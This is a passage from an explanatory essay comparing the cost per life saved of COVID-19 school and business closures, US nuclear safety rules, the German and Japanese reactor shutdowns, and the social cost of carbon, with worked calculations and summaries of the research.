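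The $532 billion is hard to reconcile with Goolsbee and Syverson's result, because it would mean that business closures alone caused more than 60 percent of the GDP shortfall. If Barrot and colleagues overstated how much the orders changed people's behavior, they probably overstated both the cost and the lives saved, so the cost per life saved could still be closer to the truth than either figure alone.

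The closures reduced deaths about one and a half times as much in areas where jobs involve a lot of close contact as in other areas, while the losses of profits and wages were similar everywhere. As with the dams above towns and above farmland, an order limited to the high-contact areas could have cost less per life saved.

### Eleven measures and the cost of closing schools

Irons and Raftery studied the restrictions of 2020 as a whole. They estimated how many people in each state were infected each week, using deaths, reported cases and surveys that tested random samples of people. They then compared the spread of the virus with the strength of eleven measures, including mask mandates, contact tracing and closures of schools and workplaces. To separate the effects of policy from those of fear, they adjusted for deaths and recoveries in the previous week. Finally, they put a dollar value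 on the infections and on each measure.

In one model, 1.24 million Americans would have died of COVID-19 in 2020 without any measures against it, compared with about 375,000 under the measures states used. The measures therefore saved an estimated 860,000 lives, with a range of 560,000 to 1.19 million.

Mask mandates reduced transmission by 19 percent, and a group of six distancing measures, from stay-at-home orders to canceled events, reduced it by about the same amount. School closures reduced it by about 8 percent and workplace closures by 5 percent. All eleven policies at full strength would have halved transmission, while private caution reduced it by about 11 percent on average. In this model, policy accounted for most of the reduction in transmission, whereas Goolsbee and Syverson found that fear caused most of the economic damage. Both can be true, since a mask mandate slows the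 virus without emptying stores. But the model measures fear by the previous week's deaths and recoveries, which is a rough measure. If people were more cautious than those numbers suggest, some of the lives the model attributes to policy were saved by private caution.

School closures were by far the most expensive measure per life saved. They saved about 77,200 lives at a cost of $2 trillion, or $25.9 million per life, with a range of $8.4 million to $156.4 million. Almost all of the cost is income the students will not earn as adults.

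The loss of schooling barely shows in 2020 GDP because the students were not yet working. The education economists Hanushek and Woessmann estimated that losing a third of a school year would lower a US student's earnings by 3 percent for life. If all twelve grades in school in 2020 lost that much, the loss would eventually affect about a quarter of the workforce. Total earnings would fall further below their old path as each class started work, until by the late 2030s they were about 0.8 percent lower. The gap would start to close only when these workers retired, in the 2060s, so lost schooling would act as a growth loss for several decades. The loss could be larger if a less skilled workforce also slowed innovation, which would hold back the incomes of people who missed no school.

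The size of this loss is very uncertain. Irons and Raftery used a low estimate, in which losing a third of a school year costs 9 percent of one year's GDP in present value. Hanushek and Woessmann's estimate is 69 percent, which would put the lost learning at about $14 trillion and raise the cost per life saved to nearly $190 million. Irons and Raftery think a likely reason for the gap is that the lower estimate assumes remote lessons are 90 percent as effective as ordinary ones.

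The number of lives saved is uncertain too. An earlier version of Irons and Raftery's study, *US COVID-19 school closure was not cost-effective, but other measures were* (2024), lists other estimates of how much school closures reduced transmission. One study of the first wave, mainly in Europe, found a 38 percent reduction, and a study of the second wave found 7 percent. If the 38 percent figure applied to the United States throughout 2020, the cost per life saved would be far lower. Irons and Raftery point out that many European schools later reopened without large increases in transmission, which makes the 7 percent figure more plausible.

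Even so, their result does not rule out closing schools in a deadlier pandemic. Closures cost about the same whether a disease is mild or deadly, so the cost per life saved falls as the disease becomes more dangerous. One study they cite found that closures were not worth their cost in a pandemic like the mild 2009 flu but were in one like the 1918 flu, although it did not consider other ways to slow the disease.

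In Irons and Raftery's model of 2020, the cheapest combination of policies used masks, testing, contact tracing and distancing all year, closed workplaces when infections rose, and never closed schools beyond the usual 16 weeks of vacation. It would have prevented 195,000 more deaths than the states' actual policies did. The total burden of the pandemic, including the value of the lives lost, would have fallen from $4.6 trillion to $1.9 trillion. Irons and Raftery identified this combination with hindsight, but they found that choosing the cheapest policy week by week would have done nearly as well. The states apparently could have had more safety for less money, so what they paid is a poor guide to the lowest price of safety.

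### The average for the whole response

A rough average takes the whole shortfall in GDP and divides it by the lives that policy saved, rounded to 900,000:

(0.04 × $21 trillion) ÷ 900,000 = $840 billion ÷ 900,000 ≈ $0.9 million per life saved.

With Irons and Raftery's estimate of 860,000 lives saved, the cost is just under $1 million per life. Both figures are far below the usual value of a statistical life, so the response appears to have been worth its cost. They also overstate the cost of policy per life saved, because they include losses from private caution and illness but count only the lives saved by policy. If government orders caused between an eighth and three-fifths of the shortfall, the cost falls to between $0.1 million and $0.6 million per life.

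Other corrections raise the average. Adding the $2 trillion of lost learning to the $840 billion brings it to about $3.3 million per life, more than three times the rough figure. GDP also leaves out the loss of liberty. People could not visit dying relatives or hold funerals, and many lived alone for months. Nobody knows what they would have paid to avoid this. If the average for 330 million Americans was $1,000, it would add $330 billion, or about $0.4 million per life. At $10,000 each, it would add almost $4 million per life, more than all the other costs combined.

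Government aid to households and firms is harder to classify. Most of it was a transfer, like the tax on dams, and adding all of it to the lost GDP would count some losses twice. But the government borrowed the money, and the taxes that eventually repay it may discourage some work and investment in later years.

The shortfall and the lives saved are both for 2020, but some of the economic loss came later, and some people whom the restrictions protected in 2020 caught the virus and died in 2021. The restrictions were worth much more because vaccines arrived at the end of 2020. Without vaccines, many of the deaths that the restrictions prevented would only have been postponed.

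| Policy and estimate | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response, rough average | $840 billion | 900,000 | $0.9 million |
| Whole response, with lost learning | $2.84 trillion | 860,000 | $3.3 million |
| Business closures, 2020 draft | $169 billion | 29,000 | $6 million |
| Business closures, epidemic model | $532 billion | 502,000 | $1.1 million |
| Business closures, linear model | $532 billion | 184,000 | $2.9 million |
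| School closures | $2 trillion | 77,200 | $26 million |

Whether these policies were worth their cost depends on the value of preventing a COVID-19 death. Irons and Raftery use $4.47 million, which reflects the few years that many victims had left, and also test $10.63 million, which ignores age. The 2020 draft's estimate of $6 million would make the closures too expensive at the first value and worthwhile at the second. The central estimate for schools is higher than both values.

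### Forecasts, critics and the assumptions that divide them

During the first wave, Greenstone and Nigam projected that moderate social distancing would save 1.7 million American lives by October 1, 2020, a benefit worth about $8 trillion, as Irons and Raftery report. In that projection, the vast majority of the benefit went to people aged 50 or older. The $8 trillion is the most that distancing could cost and still be worthwhile, not an estimate of its actual cost.

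Thunström and colleagues forecast that distancing would save 1.24 million lives and reduce GDP by $7.2 trillion, or $5.8 million per life saved. If each life is valued at $10 million, the benefits are $12.4 trillion, well above the cost. At Irons and Raftery's value of $4.47 million, the benefits are only $5.5 trillion, which is less than the cost. Irons and Raftery still conclude that distancing was worth its cost at the lower value, because they estimate much less economic damage. The GDP loss that Thunström and colleagues forecast is more than eight times the entire GDP shortfall of 2020.

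According to *Impact of COVID-19 Containment Measures on Unemployment*, Hall, Jones and Klenow estimated that people would be willing to give up as much as 41 percent of consumption if the virus would otherwise kill 0.81 percent of the population.

Forecasts of the benefit also depended on assumptions about what people would do without government orders. A well-known projection from Imperial College London put US deaths at 2.2 million if nobody changed their behavior. Irons and Raftery's figure of 1.24 million is lower partly because they assume that frightened people would have protected themselves. Using the higher figure credits government policy with hundreds of thousands of lives that people's own caution would have saved.

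The Canadian economist Douglas Allen took this argument furthest. In *Covid-19 Lockdown Cost/Benefits* (2022), he reviewed the research and concluded that lockdowns had at best a marginal effect on deaths, since people either ignored them or would have stayed at home anyway. He measured the harm as the amount of life people would give up to avoid a year of lockdown. At two months each, the loss to Canada's 38 million people comes to more than 6 million years of life. His middle estimate was that the costs were 141 times the benefits. Allen is right to count lost liberty, which most studies leave out, but nobody has observed people making the trade he describes. The ratio depends even more on his small estimate of lives saved, which conflicts with both Barrot and colleagues and Irons and Raftery.

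In *The Benefits of Coronavirus Suppression* (2021), James Broughel and Michael Kotrous valued lives only by lost production. This method lowers the estimated benefit of restrictions because it counts the death of a retired person as a relatively small loss. They still found that suppressing the first wave added more to production than it took away, with benefits of roughly $630 billion to $765 billion and costs of $214 billion to $332 billion. The result depends on their forecast of infections without the restrictions.

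In *Lives saved and lost in the first six months of the US COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), Olga Yakusheva and colleagues compared lives saved with lives lost, which avoided putting a dollar value on life. They estimated that public health measures saved between 866,000 and 1.7 million people, while the economic downturn would eventually kill between 58,000 and 245,000. The result is less clear in years of life adjusted for health, with 4.9 million to 9.7 million saved and 2.1 million to 8.9 million lost, because the people killed by the downturn would be younger. The estimates imply that each person saved from COVID-19 gained between five and six healthy years, while each person killed by the downturn lost about 36.

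Both of those numbers seem skewed in favor of the critics of restrictions. Barrot and colleagues found that the people saved by business closures gained about 13 years of expected life, or about ten after adjusting for health. And if one death results from every $50 million to $100 million of lost income, the $840 billion shortfall would cause only 8,400 to 16,800 deaths, well below Yakusheva and colleagues' lowest estimate. Yakusheva and colleagues also attributed the whole downturn to the measures, although much of it would have happened anyway. With these corrections, the measures probably saved both lives and years of life on balance. Lost schooling could still change that conclusion, since it reduces the incomes of people who have most of their lives ahead of them.

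### What officials could have known

Few of these numbers were available when governors decided. Barrot and colleagues warn that their calculation, made after the fact, differs from the one decision makers faced in spring 2020, when both the danger of the virus and the economic cost of closures were highly uncertain. The states' later choices are somewhat better evidence of how much economic loss governors would accept. Of the 45 orders closing businesses, 35 had a fixed end date, and governors extended all but three of those. By then they had seen unemployment rise and still judged the closures worth continuing for a few more weeks. Most lifted them during May, but case numbers were falling while fear of infection and public opposition were also changing, so the reopening dates don't show the most economic loss they would accept.

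Official inquiries have looked mainly at timing. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in its November 2025 report on political decision-making, found that the government had done too little, too late. According to modeling that the inquiry accepted, starting the lockdown a week earlier, on March 16, 2020, would have reduced deaths in England in the first wave by about 23,000. The inquiry also found that a lockdown might have been shorter, or unnecessary, if the government had introduced milder measures sooner. If so, some of the lockdown's economic cost resulted from the delay, and the total is a poor guide to what the milder measures would have cost.

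## What nuclear safety rules and nuclear shutdowns cost

Nuclear regulators in the United States have published a price for safety since 1975, whereas state governors never announced what they would pay to prevent a COVID-19 death. Safety often cost far more than the regulators said it was worth. The reactor shutdowns in Germany and Japan after the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident probably caused more deaths than they prevented.

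### The American price of radiation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, puts a dollar value on radiation exposure. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and the average American receives about 0.6 rem a year, half of it from natural sources. Person-rems are the sum of the doses received by everyone exposed, so one person-rem could be 1 rem to one person or 0.001 rem to each of a thousand people.

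The NRC assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe level. Under this linear no-threshold model, a person-rem causes the same expected number of deaths however many people share it. Multiplying that number by the VSL gives the price:

dollars per person-rem = VSL × (risk of death from cancer per rem).

The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis* page uses a VSL of $12.6 million and a risk of 5.8 in 10,000 per rem. In 2025 dollars, the price is therefore

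$12.6 million × 0.00058 ≈ $7,300 per person-rem.

The NRC also tests its results at $4,300 and $10,700, but those figures reflect changes only in the value of a statistical life (VSL). The risk estimate comes from the EPA and has a 90 percent range of 2.8 to 10 in 10,000. Varying only the risk estimate across that range would move the price from about $3,500 to $12,600.

The NRC's first official price for a person-rem was close to a guess. According to its 2022 review of the policy, the commission had studies in 1975 with values from $10 to $980, found no consensus, and adopted $1,000 as an interim measure. That figure lasted twenty years. From 1985, staff treated it as covering property damage outside the plant as well as deaths. In 1995 the NRC replaced it with $2,000 for health effects alone, based on a VSL of $3 million and a risk of 7.3 in 10,000 per person-rem. The evidence at the time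 could have supported a lower figure. *Value of Public Health and Safety Actions and Radiation Dose Avoided* (Baum 1994) estimated that society was willing to pay $1.4 million to $2.7 million per life saved, and suggested keeping the $1,000.

For most of this period the NRC did not adjust the price for inflation. The last column of the table shows the price adjusted for inflation using consumer prices.

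| Year | Official price per person-rem | In 2025 dollars, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $1,000 | $6,000 |
| 1994 | $1,000 | $2,200 |
| 1995 | $2,000 | $4,200 |
| 2021 | $2,000 | $2,400 |
| 2025 | $7,300 | $7,300 |

The real price fell by almost two-thirds between 1975 and 1994, and by more than 40 percent between 1995 and 2021, because the staff kept using the same dollar figure within each period. Nobody had decided that deaths from radiation mattered less. In real terms, the current price is only about a fifth higher than the interim guess of 1975.

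The rule on radioactive waste systems also still uses the old figure of $1,000 per person-rem. Once a plant's routine releases are very low, its owner need not install further controls that cost more than this for each person-rem avoided among people living within 50 miles. At the current risk estimate, that limit equals $1.7 million per life saved, about a seventh of the value of a statistical life that the NRC uses elsewhere.

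### Deciding whether to refit a plant

The price matters most when the NRC considers ordering changes, called backfits, to an existing plant. Its staff must normally show that a backfit would substantially increase safety and that the benefits justify the cost. Measures that the NRC considers necessary for "adequate protection" of the public are exempt from this test. The $7,300 is therefore what the NRC considers worth spending on extra safety, beyond a minimum it requires regardless of cost.

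Suppose engineers propose a $20 million backup cooling system for a plant with 30 years left to run. It would lower the annual chance of core damage, in which the fuel overheats and starts to melt, from 3 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. Suppose also that one core-damage accident in ten leads to a large release of radiation, which would expose the population to 5 million person-rem and cause $100 billion of property damage. Over 30 years, the system would prevent an expected

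0.00001 × 30 = 0.0003 core-damage accidents,

and a tenth as many large releases. It would avoid an expected dose of 0.00003 × 5 million = 150 person-rem, which is worth about $1.1 million at the official price. It would also avoid an expected $3 million of property damage. If we ignore discounting and the owner's own losses, the benefits come to $4.1 million and do not justify the $20 million cost.

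An expected dose of 150 person-rem corresponds to 0.087 deaths. The system would cost $17 million after subtracting the avoided property damage, or about $195 million per life saved. The figure is high because the plant is already very safe. At a plant with ten times the risk, the same system would lower the annual chance of core damage from 3 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The benefits would then be $41 million, and the avoided property damage alone would cover the cost. Each improvement that regulators require leaves less risk for the next one to remove, so the cost per life saved can reach hundreds of millions of dollars even if the equipment works as intended.

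Another way to state the price doesn't require assuming a death toll. Spending $20 million to lower the chance of core damage by 0.03 percentage points works out to about $67 billion per accident prevented. The system is therefore worth having only if the average core-damage accident would do at least that much harm. In this example the average is about $14 billion, because nine out of ten accidents release little radiation.

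Most of the deaths in such calculations are cancers that nobody could trace to the accident. A large population receives small doses, and the linear model predicts a few extra deaths among people who already have roughly a 20 percent chance of dying of cancer. If very small doses are harmless, the true cost per life saved is even higher. Baum found that most of the countries in the 1994 review that put a price on avoiding radiation set the price per unit of dose for very small doses at only a seventh to a tenth of the price for larger ones.

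### The British rule of gross disproportion

British law can require employers to take safety precautions that cost more than their benefits are worth. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a death in a coal mine, the Court of Appeal interpreted this to mean that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

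The law does not define gross disproportion. Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, cites the multiples that officials used at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s. Costs could be up to twice the benefits for low risks to the public, three times for risks to workers, and ten times for high risks. The official British value for preventing one death was £1.83 million in 2016, so a nuclear operator might have to spend between £3.7 million and £18.3 million per life saved, depending on the multiple.

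Philip Thomas and Ian Waddington argue that the official value is about ten times too low. According to a University of Bristol press release, *Research review shows that nuclear safety is valued too low* (2017), they trace the official value to a 20-year-old survey of 167 people. The survey team had discarded the results of an earlier survey. Thomas and Waddington think the team rejected the wrong survey, and that the discarded answers support a value of £16 million to £22 million.

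The team discarded them because many people in the first survey offered about the same amount for risk reductions of different sizes. Someone who would pay £50 to avoid either a risk of 1 in 100,000 or a risk of 3 in 100,000 has a VSL of £5 million by the first answer and £1.7 million by the second. Thomas and Waddington consider such answers rational, perhaps because people have only so much to spend on safety. Even so, the answers cannot establish a single value. Members of the survey team, including Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes, rejected an earlier version of the criticism in 2015 and defended their method.

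The complaint about the small sample is fair, but the higher figure is no better supported. The J-value, another method Thomas has developed for valuing safety, gives about four times the official figure, or roughly £7 million. That is less than half the lowest value he and Waddington draw from the discarded survey, and it is closer to the values American agencies use.

### Why American reactors became so expensive

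Construction costs are better evidence of what safety cost in practice than official prices, which show what regulators were prepared to require. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Overnight costs leave out interest, as if each plant were built in a single night.

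American reactors that began construction in 1967 cost roughly $600 to $900 per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars. For those begun in 1972, the cost had risen to between $1,800 and $2,500, even for reactors that opened before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Most of the reactors still under construction at the time of the accident cost $3,000 to $6,000. The accident led to new rules and long delays, but costs had more than doubled before it. Construction costs fell in South Korea over several decades, so rising costs are not inherent in the technology.

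Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler objected in 2017 that overnight costs leave out much of the problem because they exclude interest. Interest accrues for much longer on a plant that takes twelve years to build instead of six, and new safety rules issued during construction were one cause of delay. They also noted that nobody had independently audited the Korean figures. Lovering and colleagues replied that overnight costs are the fairest way to compare countries with different interest rates. This is a reasonable defense for comparisons between countries, but an estimate of what a safety rule cost should include the interest on the delay it caused.

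Lovering and colleagues did not estimate how much of the increase came from safety rules, but Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did, in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020). They divided the cost of a standard American reactor into dozens of components and examined why each became more expensive between 1976 and 1987. Safety requirements accounted for roughly 30 percent of the increase. More than half came from "soft" costs such as engineering services and the supervision of workers, some of which also count as safety costs. The containment building more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. At recent plants, workers completed as little as one-thirteenth as much work in a given time as the industry had expected.

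The 30 percent is uncertain, because it is hard to say why a site needs more supervisors. Some were there to document welds for inspectors, while others were coping with late drawings. But it gives a starting point for a rough calculation. Suppose the cost of a 1,000-megawatt plant rose by $2,500 per kilowatt, or $2.5 billion, and safety rules caused 30 percent of this, or $750 million. Suppose the rules reduced the annual chance of core damage from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 10,000 for 40 years. The chance of an accident over the plant's life then falls by about

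(0.0005 − 0.0001) × 40 = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points,

at a cost of about $470 million per point. With the same accidents as in the refitting example, the rules would prevent 4.6 expected deaths and $160 million of property damage, so the cost is about $127 million per life saved.

This result depends heavily on how often core damage leads to a large release. If half of all core damage accidents caused one, instead of a tenth, the rules would avoid $800 million of property damage, which would cover their cost even without counting lives saved. The containment held at Three Mile Island, but the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima released large amounts of radiation. Chernobyl had no Western-style containment, so these three accidents don't show which assumption is right for an American plant.

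Critics of nuclear regulation have published far higher estimates of the cost per life saved. *Nuclear Power is Too Safe*, by Devanney, cites the physicist Bernard Cohen's estimate that the industry was spending $2.5 billion per life saved at the margin, enough to vaccinate 125 million children. Cohen blamed regulation for a fourfold rise in the real cost of a plant. If safety rules caused only 30 percent of that rise, his estimate would fall to about $750 million, still more than fifty times the usual VSL. It would fall further if he underestimated how often accidents happen or how much harm they do, because it assumes a low expected death toll from them. The collection by Tengs and colleagues also lists radiation controls with very high costs, though it includes measures that no agency adopted.

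### Germany's shutdown

In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident began, the German government ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut down. Eight of Germany's 17 reactors never operated commercially again, and the last three closed in April 2023. No German plant had suffered an accident. The closures were meant to remove the risk of one, so it should be possible to estimate their cost, as with any other safety measure.

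Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated the cost of closing Germany's reactors in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022). To work out how much each power plant would have produced if the reactors had kept running, they trained a machine-learning model on hourly records. It predicted each plant's output from conditions such as electricity demand, fuel prices, and available wind and nuclear power. They then used the model to predict output with the closed reactors still available.

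Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The published paper puts the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution. A 2019 draft estimated about $12 billion and 1,100 additional deaths a year. The published range is lower, so the draft's death toll may also be too high.

The estimates assume that without the closures, the reactors would have kept running and wind and solar power would have grown just as they did. That is plausible for the first years, because Germany subsidized renewable energy under separate laws and had extended the reactors' operating lives only a few months before the accident. It is less certain for later years, when the older reactors would have needed expensive work and the closures may have strengthened support for renewables. The estimates may also overstate the harm from carbon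 dioxide, because the European Union caps total emissions from power plants, so burning more coal in Germany could lower emissions elsewhere. But the cap doesn't cover soot and the other local pollutants that cause most of the deaths.

On the other side is the accident risk that the closures removed. Devanney estimates that the world has had one release at least as large as Three Mile Island's for roughly every 4,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, eight reactors have a 0.2 percent chance of such an accident each year. To offset 1,100 deaths a year from pollution, the average accident would have to kill

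1,100 ÷ 0.002 = 550,000 people.

If the pollution caused only half as many deaths, the accident would still have to kill 275,000 people. The higher estimates of Chernobyl's eventual death toll are in the tens of thousands. The average accident would have to cost €1.5 trillion to €4 trillion to justify a yearly cost of €3 billion to €8 billion. In 2016, the Japanese government estimated the cost of Fukushima at ¥21.5 trillion, a little under $200 billion.

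### Japan's shutdown

Japan shut down all its reactors in stages after the Fukushima accident. Two ran again briefly in 2012 and 2013, but no others restarted until 2015. Utilities burned more imported gas, oil and coal instead, which the trade ministry estimated added ¥3.6 trillion (roughly $36 billion) to fuel costs in fiscal 2013.

In *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (2021), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied the effect of the higher electricity prices. Prices rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power, by as much as 38 percent, so the researchers could compare changes in electricity use and deaths across regions. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died during very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less.

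A 2019 version of the study estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which had 28 percent of Japan's population. If the rest of the country had the same death rate, the total would be about 4,600. Officials had attributed roughly 1,200 deaths to the evacuation around Fukushima, and one projection put eventual deaths from the radiation at about 130. The researchers concluded that halting nuclear power had killed more people than the accident did. They did not count deaths from additional air pollution, which would raise the toll from the shutdown.

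However, the shutdown could only prevent another accident, so its benefit was the chance of a second accident multiplied by the harm it would have done, not the harm from Fukushima. Japan had about 50 other reactors. At one accident per 4,000 reactor-years, they would have had about a 5 percent chance of an accident over four years. If the average accident killed 1,330 people, as Fukushima may have done through evacuation and radiation, the shutdown prevented about 67 expected deaths and caused more than a thousand. Officials in 2011 had good reason to think that the risk from earthquakes was higher in Japan than the worldwide average. But even if the accident risk was ten times higher, the shutdown would have prevented about 670 expected deaths, roughly half of those the researchers counted in the 21 cities alone.

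A shorter closure might have been easier to justify. Inspectors needed some time to check whether other plants had the same weakness as Fukushima, where a tsunami flooded the backup generators. They can do this in the first months of a shutdown, and later years mostly add to the cost.

### When the price is negative

If a policy causes more deaths than it prevents, its cost per life saved is negative, and the number is useless for comparing policies. Suppose one policy costs $1 billion and causes ten deaths on balance, and another costs $1 billion and causes 1,000. Their costs per life saved are −$100 million and −$1 million. The second policy looks closer to breaking even, although it is far more harmful. A safety measure that saves both money and lives also has a negative cost per life saved. Stating the money and the deaths separately is better.

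By the estimates above, the shutdowns cost Germany and Japan money and increased total deaths. No VSL could justify them on safety grounds alone, because a higher VSL makes the loss larger. They are therefore poor evidence of how much either country would pay to save a life. They may show that voters fear radiation more than an equal risk from soot or cold, or that voters give more attention to deaths with an obvious cause. Some Germans also objected to nuclear waste and would have wanted the reactors closed even if an accident were impossible.

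### The rare, very large accident

Defenders of strict nuclear rules object that these calculations rely on averages. Most accidents do little harm outside the plant, but a few could do an enormous amount. If one accident in a thousand made a large city uninhabitable, it could account for most of the expected harm, yet decades of experience would probably include no such accident. An estimate based on Chernobyl and Fukushima would then be too low.

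The objection is partly right about money and disruption. The NRC's price per person-rem covers only cancers, and the commission doesn't use it for doses high enough to kill quickly. Analysts have to add the costs of evacuation and lost property separately. The Fukushima accident displaced about 160,000 people, and the harm from losing a region for decades may exceed the market value of its buildings.

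The German decision is much harder to justify this way. Suppose one serious accident in a hundred were a catastrophe, and the rest resembled Fukushima and cost about €170 billion each. For the average accident to cost €1.5 trillion, the catastrophe would have to cost about €133 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. If one accident in ten were a catastrophe, each catastrophe would still have to cost about €13 trillion, roughly five times Germany's GDP in 2011.

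Some people would also pay more to prevent 100 deaths in one accident than 100 deaths in separate accidents. British rail officials commissioned surveys on this question, and the researchers found no support for spending extra to prevent accidents with many victims. Thomas argues that their method was biased against anyone who wanted to spend more. If he is right, the usual price per death prevented is too low for nuclear accidents, even when the analyst estimates the probabilities correctly.

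### The American reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to speed up licensing and review its regulations in Executive Order 14300, which set a goal of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. He also told the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and the principle of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. Under ALARA, plants and hospitals must look for reasonable ways to reduce even doses that are already below the legal limits.

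The Energy Department dropped ALARA in January 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In July, the NRC proposed dropping it too. McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power* that the dose limits would stay the same and that the NRC's chairman expected little change at existing large reactors. In place of ALARA, the NRC would require stricter precautions as doses approach the limits.

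In its proposed rule, the NRC says that some dose reduction had no "reasonable stopping point". Plants' own benchmarks for spending to avoid a person-rem vary widely but are generally well above the official price. That supports the view that the industry paid more for radiation safety than its regulator thought it was worth. But some of the difference has nothing to do with health. A specialist who reaches the annual dose limit can't work in radiation areas for the rest of that year, so an employer may pay more than $7,300 to save a rem just to keep the specialist available.

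The expected savings are small. The NRC estimates them at about $9.5 million a year for the industry, or $10.5 million including regulators. *EPN Comments on NRC Radiation Framework* (2026), from the Environmental Protection Network, which is critical of the proposal, puts the savings at about 0.02 percent of the value of nuclear electricity and decommissioning work. At $7,300 per person-rem, about 1,400 person-rem of extra exposure a year would cancel them. American reactor workers together receive several thousand person-rem a year. The NRC did not estimate possible savings from new reactor designs, which could be larger. Still, if its estimate is roughly right, ALARA can't have been a major reason nuclear power is expensive.

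The NRC kept the linear model because it found no better-supported alternative. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* stresses the conflict between keeping the model and dropping the principle that rests on it. Under the model, reducing a worker's dose from 3 rem to 2 is worth $7,300, even though both doses are below the annual limit of 5 rem, so a plant that could do it for $2,000 should. A rule capping spending at $7,300 per rem avoided would have prevented excessive spending and kept the cheap reductions.

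Changes to licensing may save more, because they address delay. A final rule in October 2026 is meant to complete most contested hearings in about a year, instead of the several years they often took (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026)). Another rule lets applicants reuse safety evidence from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has already authorized. In November the NRC narrowed the role of its independent safety committee to new designs and other significant issues (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)). It has also proposed making it harder to require design changes once construction has started, according to Power Magazine. That proposal fits the evidence on construction costs best, since redesigning a half-built plant wastes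 money on labor and interest.

The NRC wants to drop a rule requiring designers to show that a new reactor could survive the impact of a large airliner. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* explains that the NRC never quantified the benefits when it adopted the rule, and now thinks the cost is not justified for future reactors. The original decision therefore doesn't show what regulators would knowingly pay per life saved.

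The reforms suggest that some earlier safety spending went beyond what the current government would accept, but they don't prove it was a mistake. In 2021 the NRC rejected petitions to abandon both ALARA and the linear model. The science changed little over the next five years, but the president's policy changed. Demand for electricity also grew, partly because of data centers, and this made delays to new reactors more costly. The NRC's official price per person-rem did not fall, but a higher cost of delay can justify less caution even at the same value of life. The old rules might therefore have been reasonable when adopted and too strict by 2026.

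## What climate policy has paid to reduce warming

Climate policy also has an official price for harm, measured per tonne of carbon dioxide instead of per person-rem. People use "the cost of carbon" to mean several different things. The *social cost of carbon* is the estimated money value of all the harm from emitting one more tonne. An *abatement cost* is what someone spends to avoid emitting a tonne. Economists also use models to estimate how much GDP the world would give up to keep warming below a target.

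Only the abatement costs of policies in force show what anyone has paid to reduce warming. The social cost of carbon, like the value of a statistical life, measures what a reduction in emissions is worth, and a government can publish a high figure and then do very little. The GDP estimates describe policies that most countries haven't adopted.

### The estimated harm from one tonne

EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) uses four steps to estimate the harm from emitting one more tonne of greenhouse gas. It first projects population, income and emissions to 2300. It then uses a climate model to calculate how much warmer each later year would be if the world emitted one more tonne now. Three separate damage models put a money value on the extra warming, including effects such as deaths from heat and lower crop yields. Finally, the report discounts the harm in each later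 year back to the year of the emission. It repeats the calculation many times with different assumptions and averages the results.

The main estimate in *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* is $190 for a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020, at a discount rate of 2 percent. It falls to $120 at 2.5 percent and rises to $340 at 1.5 percent. At the 2 percent rate, the estimate is higher for later emissions, at $230 for 2030 and $310 for 2050, partly because they warm a world that is already hotter.

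Any harm the models leave out counts as zero, so the EPA thinks its figures are probably too low. The OECD notes that deaths make up an estimated 50 to 80 percent of the total, but older models almost ignored them. In a model by economist William Nordhaus, deaths accounted for less than 5 percent of the damage. *The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) added deaths from heat and cold to that model, which raised the social cost of carbon from $37 to $258.

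### How the American figure rose and disappeared

| Period | Official US figure per tonne | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| First Trump administration | $1 to $7 | 3% to 7% |
| Biden administration, 2021 | $51 | 3% |
| EPA, 2023 | $190 | 2% |
| Since 2025 | None in general use | |

The first three rows come from *EPA releases updated elevated estimates for the social cost of greenhouse gases* (2024). The lowest figures counted only harm inside the United States, although a tonne does most of its harm in other countries, wherever it is emitted. The increase from $51 to $190 came from new models and a lower discount rate. At a rate of 2.5 percent, the EPA's new models raised the estimate by more than half, from $76 in 2021 to $120. Resources for the Future's *Updated estimates of the social cost of greenhouse gases* defends the lower rate on the ground that market interest rates had fallen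 since officials calculated the 3 percent rate in 2003.

In 2025 the White House told agencies to leave climate damage out of their cost-benefit analyses unless the law required them to include it, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules*. In practice, this sets the value of the harm from a tonne of emissions at zero.

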